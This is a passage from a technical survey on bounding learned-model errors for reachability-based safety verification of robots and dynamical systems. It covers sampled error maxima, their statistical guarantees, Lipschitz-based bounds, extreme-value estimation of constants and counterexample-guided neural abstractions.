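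They also assume less about the box than the inclusion theorem needs. They assume that at any state, adding some element of the box to the learned dynamics approximates the true dynamics more closely. The theorem needs an element that makes up the whole difference. In the one-dimensional example, where the surrogate's error is 0.15, a box of $\pm 0.1$ satisfies the weaker assumption, because adding 0.1 brings the surrogate closer to the plant. But the inflated next state is then at most $0.5x + 1$, which stays below 2 whenever $x$ is below 2. The analysis would therefore give a false proof of safety, since the plant passes 2 on the fourth step.

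Once they have the box, Gupta and Hwang handle it rigorously. They represent a set of states by a function $V$ that is positive outside the set and zero or negative inside it. To find the states from which the robot could hit an obstacle, they start with such a function for the obstacle and solve a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a partial differential equation for $V$, backwards in time:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min\Big\{0,\ \nabla V \cdot G(x) - \sum_i \Big|\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i}\Big|\,\hat\varepsilon_i\Big\} = 0.$$

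Here $G$ is the surrogate's closed-loop rate of change and $\hat\varepsilon_i$ is the half-width of the box in coordinate $i$. The sum is the contribution of the adversary that picks the error. An error lowers $V$ fastest when each component has its maximum size and the opposite sign to the matching partial derivative of $V$. The worst error therefore always lies at a corner of the box, and the solver doesn't have to search for it. The minimum with zero means the set can only grow as the solver moves back in time. Computing time increases exponentially with the number of state coordinates.

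The ground robot was simulated, so its true dynamics were available for comparison. Gupta and Hwang trained three surrogates on 300, 600 and 1,000 samples, with three controllers for each, and computed the states reachable from the start under both the inflated surrogate and the true dynamics. In all nine cases, both computations showed that the controller was unsafe because the robot could hit one of the two obstacles. They also checked the computed sets of safe starting positions against randomly sampled trajectories. The match was closest for the surrogate trained on 300 samples, with small errors for the other two. For a simulated drone, the computed safe set was smaller than the sampled one, so the error was on the cautious side.

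These comparisons test the whole pipeline and are weak evidence about the error box. Its half-widths were between 0.0009 and 0.0036, while the goal was 7.5 units from the start, so the surrogate might have produced the same verdicts with no error term. A controller that barely clips an obstacle would be a harder test.

### Errors of whole trajectories

Chung and colleagues apply this method to rollout errors. Their network takes the parameters of a manoeuvre, such as the speed at which a car enters a drift, and outputs the positions at all time steps at once. They run the system with randomly drawn starting positions, parameters and disturbances, and record two kinds of maximum error. The maximum final error is the largest error at the end of the manoeuvre. The maximum interval error is the largest error at any moment between two consecutive time steps, recorded separately for each interval.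 Because the network does not predict positions recursively, no factor of $L$ multiplies these errors.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that these sampled maxima are upper bounds. Chung and colleagues concede in their conclusion that the method's validity depends heavily on the number of samples. They cite a discussion of the assumption in *Goal-Reaching Trajectory Design Near Danger with Piecewise Affine Reach-avoid Computation* (2024), an earlier method that also samples errors uniformly and combines disturbances, state estimation and object detection into a single tracking error.

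The assumption is hard to meet because the guarantee is meant to hold for every disturbance in a declared set. Random disturbances can average out, as they did in the mountain car runs, and the sample may never include a steady push in one direction.

In the hardware test, a model car drifted into a parking space. The team sampled 60 parameter settings, picked one plan that the method had certified, and ran it ten times. The car reached the goal without a collision every time, which is a good result for a manoeuvre whose outcome varied considerably between runs. However, ten successes in ten runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%.

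Shen and Chou choose their disturbance bounds instead of estimating them from residuals. They use 0.05 for planning and 0.015 for low-level control when the robot pushes the T-shaped block, and 0.3 and 0.1 for a quadrotor. Chosen bounds are a reasonable way to test how much disturbance a plan can withstand, but they don't measure how far the network is from the plant. Shen and Chou describe their guarantees as relative to the learned dynamics and suggest that users add calibrated error bounds. Their training also penalises wide reachable sets, which makes a network easier to verify but doesn't show that it is accurate.

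### A region that the samples miss

The sampled maximum is not a sound bound. Suppose the surrogate's error is 0.02 almost everywhere but 1.0 in a small region, and a random held-out state falls in that region with probability 0.001. The chance that 1,000 independent samples all miss it is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

In more than a third of such tests, the engineer would report $\hat\varepsilon = 0.02$, which is too small by a factor of 50. The engineer would need about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of getting at least one in the region, and we can calculate that number only because the example specifies the region's probability. If that probability were 0.0001, even 10,000 samples would miss the region with probability 0.37.

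The controller may often visit a region that is rare in the data. For example, random exploration might hardly ever find a doorway that the controller uses on every run. The model's prediction would then be off by 1.0 on every run, while the flowpipe would allow for an error of only 0.02.

More samples can only raise the largest held-out residual, so it approaches the true largest error from below. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) calls the largest sampled gap between a simulator and a real robot an ever-increasing lower bound on the true gap.

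### What N independent samples establish

The largest held-out error supports a statistical guarantee. If $N$ held-out errors and one new error are drawn independently from the same distribution, each of the $N + 1$ values is equally likely to be the largest, so the new error exceeds the largest held-out error with probability at most $1/(N+1)$. This bound holds for any shape of distribution.

That probability is an average over all the held-out sets that could have been drawn. An engineer who has only one set may prefer to bound the share of future draws that exceed its maximum. This share is larger than $p$ only if all $N$ samples fell outside the top $p$ of the distribution, which happens with probability at most $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$, or roughly $3/N$. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* proves a bound of this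 form. With 1,000 samples, one can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of future draws exceed the maximum.

| Held-out samples | Probability that a new draw exceeds the maximum | Share of draws above it (95% confidence) | Runs of 20 steps with at least one such draw | Chance of missing a region of probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | at most 1% | at most 3% | at most 59% | 90% |
| 1,000 | at most 0.1% | at most 0.3% | at most 6% | 37% |
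| 10,000 | at most 0.01% | at most 0.03% | at most 0.6% | 0.005% |

The guarantee still holds if the samples miss the rare region, because only 0.1% of draws have an error above 0.02 and the guarantee allows 0.3%. It limits how often the error exceeds the largest held-out residual, but not by how much.

The figures in the table are for a single coordinate. With $n$ coordinates, each with its own maximum, the chance that a new draw leaves the box is at most $n/(N+1)$. The model car of Chung and colleagues needed 101 maxima, two for each of 49 intervals and three at the end. Even if all 60 trajectories had been held out, the bound would be $101/61$, which is uninformative because it is greater than 1. Errors in neighbouring intervals probably rise and fall together, so the real chance is smaller, but the number of maxima alone is not enough to work out by how much.

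### From single draws to a closed-loop run

These numbers apply only to samples from the distribution that produced the held-out data. If those data were collected with random inputs, the guarantee covers the states that random inputs lead to, but the verified controller may take the system to other states. A controller trained on the surrogate, like those of Gupta and Hwang, can even learn to steer towards states where the surrogate's predictions are too optimistic.

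In the favourable case, the closed-loop state at each of 20 steps has exactly the same distribution as the held-out states. The inclusion theorem requires the error bound only at the states the plant visits, so a run stays inside the flowpipe if none of its 20 errors exceeds the held-out maximum. Each error exceeds it with probability at most 0.3%, so the probability that at least one does is at most 20 × 0.3% = 6%, whether or not the errors are independent. Over 200 steps the limit is 60%. Lowering it to 1% for 20 steps would take about 6,000 held-out samples.

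Transitions from the same run, however, are not independent samples. If the battery is low or the floor is slippery during a run, every transition in it shares the effect, so 1,000 transitions from 50 runs can contain much less information than 1,000 independent draws. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) reports this problem on hardware. A disturbance set estimated from one run was too small for other runs, so the final version pooled 261 transitions from three. On a separate test run, the reachable sets contained 96.4%, 98.2% and 98.2% of the measurements, for targets of 90%, 95% and 99%. The paper describes the guarantee as met, though the last figure is slightly below its target. A single miss in a run of about 55 steps would explain the shortfall, so this test run is too short to show whether the sets reach 99% coverage.

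### Safety factors, noise and outliers

A common precaution is to multiply the maximum by a safety factor, say 2. This also doubles the accumulated bound, from 1.15 to 2.3 after 20 steps with $L = 1.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$. How much this helps depends on the largest errors, which are the hardest to estimate from the sample. If the errors are normally distributed, doubling the maximum of 1,000 samples makes an exceedance extremely unlikely. If they are 0.02 almost everywhere and 1.0 in a rare region, doubling the maximum does not make an exceedance any less likely. A safety factor is easier to defend when the error can change only by a limited amount between neighbouring samples.

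Process noise, such as a gust of wind, moves the plant, so its effect belongs in the error box. Sensor noise doesn't move the plant directly, but it still enters the residual and usually makes the box larger than it needs to be. For normally distributed noise, the largest of 1,000 values is typically about 3.4 standard deviations from zero, and the largest of a million about 5. The maximum keeps growing as data accumulate because no finite box contains every possible value. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) likewise concludes that if the noise is unbounded, a bounded reachable set can contain only those trajectories whose errors are not too large.

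A single bad measurement can also inflate the maximum. Suppose a motion-capture system briefly loses track of the robot and records a jump, giving a residual of 0.8. With $L = 1.1$, the error bound after 20 steps is then about 46, which makes the flowpipe useless. Deleting the point is right if it is a glitch, but the rare region would also produce residuals this large. Separate evidence of a glitch, such as the sensor's own fault signal, makes the deletion easier to justify.

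Discarding residuals simply because they are large raises the probability that a new residual exceeds the error bound, but one can calculate a limit on that probability. If an engineer decides in advance to drop the $k$ largest of $N$ residuals, a new residual exceeds the largest remaining one with probability at most $(k+1)/(N+1)$. Dropping five out of 1,000 raises this limit from 0.1% to 0.6%, which may be worthwhile if the box shrinks a lot. Conformal prediction uses this count systematically.

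### Probable coverage and closeness to the whole set

In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) study the closely related problem of estimating a reachable set from the end points of randomly started trajectories, without a surrogate. They ask how many samples are needed for the estimate to be close to the whole set in Hausdorff distance, which is at most $r$ if every point of each set lies within $r$ of the other set. An estimate that misses only 0.1% of the probability can still be far from the true set by this measure if the missing part is a thin spike or a disconnected region.

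They identify three conditions that rule this out. The sampling density must stay above some positive minimum throughout the initial set. Every point in the initial set must belong to a ball of some fixed radius inside the set, which excludes thin parts. The rate of change must be Lipschitz with constant $L$, so that trajectories that start within $e^{-LT} r$ of each other are within $r$ of each other after time $T$. Every reachable end point then has a small ball of starting points whose trajectories end within $r$ of it. Each sample has at least some minimum probability of starting in that ball, so with enough samples, at least one probably will.

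"Enough" can be a very large number. Let $n$ be the number of state coordinates, and let $R$ be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set. Liu and colleagues prove that with fewer than

$$\frac{e^{nLT} R^n}{2^{n+1} r^n} \log\frac{1}{2\delta}$$

independent samples, any method of estimation misses the accuracy $r$ with probability above $\delta$ on at least one system that meets the conditions. For $r = R/10$, $LT = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 210 samples with two state coordinates and 7.3 million with six. Doubling the horizon in the six-dimensional case raises it to about 2.9 billion. The $3/N$ rule for a single error has no such dependence. One thousand samples give the same 0.3% in any number of dimensions, because the rule makes no claim about the states in between.

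This is a worst case over a class of systems, and a particular plant may be easier. Still, in the simulated robot arms that Liu and colleagues tested, the error fell more slowly in higher dimensions. According to their fitted trends, halving the error takes about 12 times as many samples with four state coordinates and about 65 times as many with eight. Choosing the starting points adversarially, to push the estimated set outwards, reduces these factors to about 7 and 23.

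Searching for states with large residuals is a good way to discover that $\hat\varepsilon$ is too small. But states chosen by a search are not independent draws, so the $1/(N+1)$ rule does not apply to them. Even if the search finds no residual above $\hat\varepsilon$, the error could still be larger at states it did not check. Bounding the error at those states requires samples throughout the region and a limit on how fast the error can change between them.

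## Lipschitz bounds that extend measured errors to unmeasured states

A Lipschitz constant for a surrogate model's error bounds how much that error can change per unit of distance between states. An error measured at one state therefore also limits the error at nearby states, and a finite set of measurements can cover a whole region. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) classifies guarantees derived from Lipschitz continuity separately from statistical ones. A valid constant is hard to find when the plant's equations are unknown.

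### From sampled errors to a whole region

Let $z = (x, u)$ be a pair of state and input, and let $D$ now be a region of such pairs. Write $L_{\text{err}}$ for the Lipschitz constant of the error $f - g$ on $D$. For any $z$ in $D$ and any sample $z_i$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|f(z) - g(z)\| \le \|f(z_i) - g(z_i)\| + L_{\text{err}}\,\|z - z_i\|.$$

Now choose the sample nearest to $z$. Its error is at most $e_{\max}$, the largest error at any sample in $D$. Its distance from $z$ is at most $b$, the largest distance from any point of $D$ to the nearest sample. The error everywhere in $D$ is therefore at most

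$$\varepsilon = L_{\text{err}}\, b + e_{\max}.$$

Knuth, Chou, Ozay and Berenson derive this bound in *Planning with Learned Dynamics* and illustrate it with a one-dimensional plant on the interval $[-1, 2]$. The error has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1919, the largest distance from any point to its nearest sample is 0.3633, and the largest sampled error is 0.1161. The bound is therefore $0.1919 \times 0.3633 + 0.1161 \approx 0.186$, where the first term, about 0.07, accounts for the gaps between samples. They measure errors by Euclidean length, and no coordinate of an error can exceed its length in magnitude, so the same $\varepsilon$ can serve as the half-width of the error box $E$.

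With a bound of this kind, we would have detected the rare region in the previous section, where the error was 1.0 instead of 0.02. If $L_{\text{err}} = 2$ and every point of $D$ has a sample within 0.1, then any state with an error of 1.0 has a sample within 0.1 whose error is at least 0.8.

The samples may even be the training data, whereas an error term set to the largest held-out residual requires data not used in training. A network that fits its training points and oscillates between them has a small $e_{\max}$ but a large $L_{\text{err}}$, so the bound still covers the oscillation.

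The bound is sound if the plant is deterministic and the measurements are free of noise, the constant $L_{\text{err}}$ holds for every pair of points in $D$, and $b$ covers all of $D$, including corners where data are sparse.

Knuth and colleagues satisfy the premise about $b$ by building $D$ from balls of radius $r$ around training points, which makes $b$ at most $r$. But the plant must also stay in $D$ despite the error. A pair within $r - \varepsilon$ of a training point has room for an error of $\varepsilon$ on every side, so $r$ must exceed $\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ is at most $L_{\text{err}}\,r + e_{\max}$, this works if

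$$L_{\text{err}} < 1 \quad\text{and}\quad r > \frac{e_{\max}}{1 - L_{\text{err}}}.$$

In the one-dimensional example, $r$ must exceed about 0.144. The algorithm increases $r$ until $r$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, and fails if $L_{\text{err}}$ reaches 1, because the error bound could then grow as fast as the region.

Knuth and colleagues drop training points with unusually large errors before building the balls. This is safer than deleting large residuals from a held-out set, because dropping a training point also removes part of the region. If a dropped point still lies within a ball around a retained point, its error counts towards $e_{\max}$.

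### Adding the constants of plant and surrogate

If the plant's map has Lipschitz constant $L_f$ and the surrogate's has $L_g$, their difference has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_f + L_g$. This sum is a sound value for $L_{\text{err}}$ if $L_f$ and $L_g$ are both sound.

Software can compute an upper bound on the surrogate's Lipschitz constant from its weights. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) bounds each layer separately and multiplies the results. A layer of ReLU or tanh units contributes at most the norm of its weight matrix, and a layer of sigmoid units contributes at most a quarter of that norm. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) gets sharper bounds from LipSDP, a method based on semidefinite programming, and restricts them to the relevant set of inputs. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2026) reports a faster method for large networks that also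 gives tighter local bounds.

The plant's Lipschitz constant has to come from physical knowledge, such as the maximum stiffness of a spring or the steepest rise of a friction force.

The sum of the two Lipschitz constants is a loose bound because it ignores how similar the two maps are. If the plant is $0.9x$ and the surrogate is $0.88x$, the error is $0.02x$ and its constant is 0.02, but the sum is 1.78. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2024), in *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks*, show how much this matters in practice by comparing networks whose architecture enforces a chosen Lipschitz constant with ordinary networks on three simulated systems. Their models predict rates of change, so the errors below are per second.

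| System | Network | Bound on $L_g$ | Root-mean-square test error | Bound on the largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | ordinary | 18.9 | 0.074 | 2.36 |
| Linear system | constrained | 2.01 | 0.073 | 0.51 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | ordinary | 5.27 | 0.052 | 1.10 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | constrained | 4.02 | 0.052 | 0.90 |
| Friction in a robot arm | ordinary | 15.2 | 0.052 | 4.11 |
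| Friction in a robot arm | constrained | 2.55 | 0.052 | 0.83 |

The two kinds of network are almost equally accurate on test data, but the constrained ones have error bounds up to five times smaller. Even the smallest bound is about seven times the typical test error. With a model error of 0.51 and a Lipschitz constant of 2.01, Grönwall's inequality gives a state error bound of nearly 14 after two seconds, in a state space only six units wide.

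The architecture can reduce the allowance for gaps only so far. Wei and colleagues find that a network underfits the data if its Lipschitz constant is much smaller than the plant's. A surrogate that fits well therefore tends to have $L_g$ close to or above $L_f$, which makes the allowance about $2 L_f b$ or more, however accurate the surrogate is.

The bounds in the table are also not fully sound. Wei and colleagues estimated the plant's Lipschitz constant from differences between data points and assumed that the samples were dense enough. For the linear system, the estimate of 2.01 agrees with the value from the equations, but an estimate for an unknown plant couldn't be checked this way. Their theorem includes a term for errors in the measured rates of change, but the algorithm that produced the bounds omits it.

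### Why observed slopes underestimate the constant

The alternative is to estimate $L_{\text{err}}$ directly from measured errors. The slope between two samples is the difference between their errors divided by the distance between them. The Lipschitz constant is the least upper bound of this ratio over all pairs of points in $D$, so without noise the largest observed slope is a lower bound on the constant. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) makes the same point for functions in general, stating that unless the data include every point, one can construct a lower confidence bound on the constant but no upper bound.

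A Lipschitz constant estimated from samples can be zero even when the true constant is not. In an earlier example, the plant was $0.9x$ and the surrogate was $0.9x + 0.02\sin(50x)$. The error's slope reaches 1, but the error repeats about every 0.126 units. Samples spaced exactly one period apart all have the same error, so every observed slope is zero. If that shared error is also zero, the estimated bound is $\varepsilon = 0$, while the true largest error is 0.02.

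Random sampling makes such a coincidence unlikely, and several methods come with probabilistic guarantees. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) uses the rule that $N \ge \frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ samples are enough to limit the share of violations to $p$ with confidence $1 - \delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, this is the $3/N$ rule for the largest held-out residual. It has the same limitation, because a few slopes may exceed the estimate by any amount, and the bound $L_{\text{err}}\,b + e_{\max}$ needs a constant that holds for every pair.

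*On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) proves lower bounds on the number of samples any estimator needs, and proposes a least-squares estimator that achieves the best possible rate, both without noise and with Gaussian noise. *Stochastic Sample Approximations* (2025) estimates a neural network's local steepness by sampling its generalised gradients non-uniformly. Better sampling can bring an estimate closer to the true Lipschitz constant, but the largest sampled gradient is still a lower bound on that constant.

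### Fitting a distribution to the largest slopes

Knuth and colleagues try to overcome the shortfall by extrapolating from the largest observed slopes to the largest possible one. Their method, which builds on earlier work by Wood and Zhang, has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of $N_L$ random pairs of points from $D$ and compute the slope of the error for each pair.
2. Keep only the largest slope in the batch. Repeat this for $N_S$ batches to get $N_S$ maxima.
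3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Its cumulative distribution function is $\exp\!\big(-\big(\tfrac{\gamma - w}{\alpha}\big)^{\beta}\big)$ for $w < \gamma$ and 1 above. The location parameter $\gamma$ is the largest value that a maximum can take, so the fitted value $\hat\gamma$ is an estimate of $L_{\text{err}}$.
4. Compare the fitted distribution with the observed maxima in a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If the p-value is below 0.05, return no estimate.
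5. Add a margin to $\hat\gamma$. For a chosen probability $\rho$, the margin is $\Phi^{-1}(\rho)\,\xi$, where $\xi$ is the standard error of $\hat\gamma$ and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For $\rho = 0.975$ it is 1.96 standard errors.

The reverse Weibull distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the suitably rescaled maximum of a growing batch of independent draws approaches a distribution, that distribution belongs to the Fréchet, Gumbel or reverse Weibull family. Only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper limit, as the slopes of a Lipschitz function do.

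A fit can pass the test and still be wrong. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the evidence against the distribution is too weak to reject it, which is often the case with few maxima. The usual critical values also assume a distribution chosen in advance, but fitting three parameters to the same maxima pulls the two curves together and makes a rejection less likely. Above all, the test compares the curves where there are data, whereas $\gamma$ describes the upper end, where there may be none.

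Suppose the steepest slopes occur only when both points of a pair fall in a small region that makes up 0.1% of $D$. With uniform sampling, an average of one pair in a million has both points there, so 100 batches of 1,000 pairs have a 90% chance of containing no such pair. All the batch maxima then come from other pairs. A reverse Weibull may fit these maxima very well, but the margin covers only the uncertainty in estimating their upper limit, which is below the true Lipschitz constant.

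The probability $\rho$ is also asymptotic. It relies on extreme value theory, and Knuth and colleagues acknowledge that it holds only in the limit as $N_L$ goes to infinity. For one of their robot arm models, they had 275 samples to estimate the constant in a space of seven joint angles and seven inputs. Those samples form at most 137 pairs with no point in common, so twenty equal batches would have only six pairs each, which is far from the limit. Reusing points across pairs would make the maxima dependent.

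The planner needs three Lipschitz constants, one for the error and two for parts of the surrogate. If each estimate is valid with probability 0.975 and the estimates are independent, all three are valid with probability $0.975^3 \approx 0.927$. Without independence, the probability is at least 0.925. These probabilities are over the samples used for estimation. The error bound holds throughout $D$ for all time if the constants are valid, but constants that are too small may put every run at risk.

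Estimating fewer constants is one way to raise the probability. The surrogate is a known network, so certified bounds could replace estimates of its two constants, but LipSDP did not scale to Knuth and colleagues' networks, which had up to 4,000 units in a hidden layer. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025), which studies the stability of interconnected systems, derives three of its four constants analytically and estimates only the last from data.

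*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) recommends the extreme-value method for unknown dynamics and uses the fitted location parameter as the Lipschitz constant, without adding a margin. An estimate centred on the true value would then be too low about half the time.

### Cancelling the error at every step

A one-step error bound usually accumulates over the horizon. Knuth and colleagues avoid this with a feedback law that returns the surrogate to the plan in a single step. They train a surrogate of the form

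$$g(x, u) = g_0(x) + g_1(x)\,u,$$

where $g_1(x)$ is a matrix. Let $x_k$ be the planned state at step $k$ and $\tilde x_k$ the plant's actual state, at most $\varepsilon$ away. The controller solves

$$g_1(\tilde x_k)\,\tilde u_k = x_{k+1} - g_0(\tilde x_k)$$

for the input $\tilde u_k$. According to the surrogate, this input leads exactly to the planned state $x_{k+1}$. The plant differs from the surrogate by at most $\varepsilon$, so it ends up within $\varepsilon$ of $x_{k+1}$, and the same argument applies at the next step. The old error disappears every time, and only the new one remains.

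This requires at least as many inputs as state coordinates, because the equation has one row per coordinate and one unknown per input. A robot arm with velocity commands meets this requirement, since seven commands control seven joint angles. The same arm with torque commands does not, because its state also includes the joint velocities, and seven inputs would have to control 14 coordinates. A car doesn't qualify either, because it cannot move straight sideways.

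The correction must also respect the limits of the motors. The planner doesn't know $\tilde x_k$ in advance, so it uses the Lipschitz constants $L_0$ of $g_0$ and $L_1$ of $g_1$ to bound the change in input:

$$\|\tilde u_k - u_k\| \le \frac{\|g_1(x_k)^+\|\,\varepsilon\,(L_1 \|u_k\| + L_0)}{1 - \|g_1(x_k)^+\|\,\varepsilon L_1},$$

where $g_1(x_k)^+$ is the pseudo-inverse, a generalised inverse that also exists for matrices that are not square. Take a system with one coordinate, $g_1 = 0.2$, $L_0 = 1$, $L_1 = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$. For a planned input of 0.5, the correction is at most about 0.11. If inputs can't exceed 1, a planned input of 0.95 is too close to the limit and the planner rejects it.

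The proof uses the error bound at the corrected pair $(\tilde x_k, \tilde u_k)$, which must therefore lie in $D$. The published planner allows for a deviation of $\varepsilon$ from the planned pair, but the corrected pair can deviate by more. In the example, the state deviates by at most 0.02 and the input by up to 0.11. A margin that also covers the change in input would keep the corrected pair in $D$.

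Knuth and colleagues tested the method in simulation, with $\rho = 0.975$ for each constant. The tracking error is the distance between the planned and the actual state.

| Experiment | Samples for $L_{\text{err}}$ | Estimate of $L_{\text{err}}$ plus margin | Bound $\varepsilon$ | Worst tracking error | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D system | 1,000 | 0.117 + 0.001 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 70 |
| Quadrotor | 1,000,000 | 0.205 + 0.011 | 0.134 | 0.008 or 0.011 | 100 |
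| 7-joint arm | 275 | 0.087 + 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 25 |
| 7-joint arm with obstacles | 1,696 | 0.156 + 0.010 | 0.111 | 0.107 | 20 |

For the quadrotor, the paper's table gives a worst error of 0.008 and its text gives 0.011, both less than a tenth of the bound. In the 2D system and the arm with obstacles, the worst errors came within 8% and 4% of their bounds, respectively. No run exceeded its bound, but this cannot confirm that the constants are valid, because the runs visited only a small part of each region.

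In the 2D system, keeping tracking error low required both staying near the data and using feedback. A standard planner that ignored the trusted region produced plans with a worst tracking error of 15.2, even with feedback. Plans inside the trusted region had an average worst error of 12.8 without feedback.

The arm's safety guarantee has another gap because the planner checked for collisions only at sampled joint positions within $\varepsilon$ of the plan, and this check can miss a collision between samples. No such collision occurred in the 20 runs.

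### Noisy measurements

Noise can make a Lipschitz estimate based on slopes far too large or undefined. If each measured error may be off by 0.02, two samples 0.001 apart can show a slope of 40 even though the true error is constant. If two samples at the same point have different outcomes, computing the slope means dividing by zero. This is why Knuth and colleagues assume a deterministic plant.

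Set-membership identification replaces this assumption with a bound $c$ on the noise. It considers every function that has a given Lipschitz constant and passes within $c$ of each measurement, and takes the smallest and largest values that these functions reach. *Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces* (2019) applies this to the difference between a plant and its model, which is the error needed here. For one coordinate, let $y_i$ be the residual measured at $z_i$. The true error at $z$ then lies between

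$$\max_i \big(y_i - c - L_{\text{err}}\|z - z_i\|\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \min_i \big(y_i + c + L_{\text{err}}\|z - z_i\|\big).$$

Suppose the residual is 0.10 at $x = 0$ and 0.04 at $x = 1$, with $c = 0.02$ and $L_{\text{err}} = 0.1$. At $x = 0.5$, the first measurement alone limits the error to $[0.03, 0.17]$. The second lowers the upper limit to 0.11. *Modeling of Dynamical Systems via Successive Graph Approximations* (2019) constructs a similar envelope from quadratic inequalities, one for each data point.

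If the noise comes from a sensor, these limits already bound the error that matters for the flowpipe. Process noise can shift the next state by up to another $c$, so the error box must include that shift.

The result depends on both $L_{\text{err}}$ and $c$, and here too data can refute the assumed constants but not confirm them. In the check that *Control of nonlinear systems* (2014) describes, at least one constant is too small if no function is consistent with the data and both constants. The check can't determine which one, because raising either enough restores consistency.

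Several procedures choose the smallest constant that passes this check. The LACKI rule (Lazily Adapted Lipschitz Constant Kinky Inference), which *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) analyses, updates the smallest consistent Lipschitz constant as new data arrive. The estimate converges to the best constant only as the number of samples goes to infinity. *Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces* finds the smallest noise bound consistent with the data, then multiplies it by a factor slightly above 1. *Data-driven system analysis of nonlinear systems using polynomial approximation* (2021) finds bounds on higher derivatives by repeated halving, and warns that they may still be too small. The error bound from any of these procedures is conditional on a constant that the data do not contradict but also do not prove correct.

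### The cost of dimension

Even with a known $L_{\text{err}}$, the gap $b$ is hard to make small when there are many dimensions. Knuth and colleagues used 9 million evenly spread samples to train the surrogate for a quadrotor with six state coordinates and six inputs. A grid of 9 million points in 12 dimensions has $9{,}000{,}000^{1/12} \approx 3.8$ points per axis. Halving the gap takes $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ times as many points, or about 37 billion.

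The next table gives the size of a grid that has a sample within 0.1 of every point in a box with sides of length 2.

| State and input coordinates | Points per axis | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 225 |
| 4 | 20 | 160,000 |
| 6 | 25 | 244 million |
| 12 | 35 | 3.4 billion billion |

The number of samples per axis also rises with dimension, because the corners of a cell get farther from its centre. *ReachNN* uses a formula of this type to choose a grid when it compares a neural controller with a polynomial approximation. Each of its samples is a quick evaluation of two known functions, but sampling a real plant requires an experiment.

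Estimating the constant also takes more samples as the dimension grows. For uniform random samples, *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the probability that the largest sampled slope falls short of the constant by more than $\delta$. In the worst case, the bound is $3\exp(-n\kappa\delta^{2d-1})$ for $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions, where $\kappa$ depends on $d$. Halving $\delta$ while keeping the same bound takes 8 times as many samples in two dimensions and about 8.4 million times as many in twelve.

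A uniform grid is wasteful if the error is small in most places. Where the error is far below its maximum, a few samples are enough to show that it can't reach the maximum nearby. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz study how many evaluations it takes to find and certify the maximum of a Lipschitz function to within an accuracy $\alpha$. For the size of the error on $D$, with maximum $m$, their result implies that the best possible number is nearly proportional to

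$$\int_D \frac{dz}{\big(m - \|f(z) - g(z)\| + \alpha\big)^d}.$$

Regions where the error is close to $m$ contribute most to the integral. If the error is about equally large everywhere, the number of samples grows like $1/\alpha^d$, and any choice of sampling points needs about as many samples as the full grid.

The remaining option is to shrink the region. If the controller is fixed, the state determines the input, which reduces the quadrotor's 12 dimensions to six. The same 9 million points would then give about 14 per axis, but the bound would no longer apply to other controllers. Knuth and colleagues instead kept the arm close to recorded motions. Their smaller training set had 2,475 points in 14 dimensions, which is fewer than two per axis for a full grid, so the bound could hold only in a narrow region around those motions.

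## Certified error bounds when the true equations are known

When a neural network approximates known equations, software can evaluate both the network and the equations over whole regions instead of at isolated points. For example, interval arithmetic can prove without sampling that $\sin x$ lies between 0.841 and 0.892 for every $x$ between 1.0 and 1.1. A program can bound the network's output on the same region from its weights. It can then prove a limit on the difference between the network and the equations without estimating a Lipschitz constant from data.

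Approximating known equations can be useful when the available tools cannot analyse the originals, or can do so only slowly. For example, the water level in a tank that drains under its own pressure follows $\dot x = 1.5 - \sqrt{x}$, and the slope of $\sqrt{x}$ is infinite at $x = 0$. Flow\* builds its flowpipes from derivatives, so it cannot start from an empty tank. A ReLU network that approximates the equation has a finite slope everywhere.

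Write $F_{\text{ref}}$ for the rate of change in the reference model and $G$ for the surrogate's. The aim is to prove that

$$\|F_{\text{ref}}(x) - G(x)\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } x \in D.$$

### Training against counterexamples

Abate and colleagues call a network with such a bound a neural abstraction. They construct one in a loop:

1. Sample states from $D$, evaluate the equations at each, and train a ReLU network to minimise the squared error.
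2. Set $\varepsilon$ somewhat above the largest error among the samples, or choose a target in advance.
3. Ask the solver dReal for a state in $D$ where the error exceeds $\varepsilon$. dReal handles formulas over the real numbers that contain sines, exponentials and roots.
4. If dReal finds such a state, add it and some nearby states to the training data and go back to the first step. If dReal proves that no such state exists, stop.

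Computer scientists call this scheme counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The largest sampled error is a first guess at $\varepsilon$, which the solver confirms or refutes.

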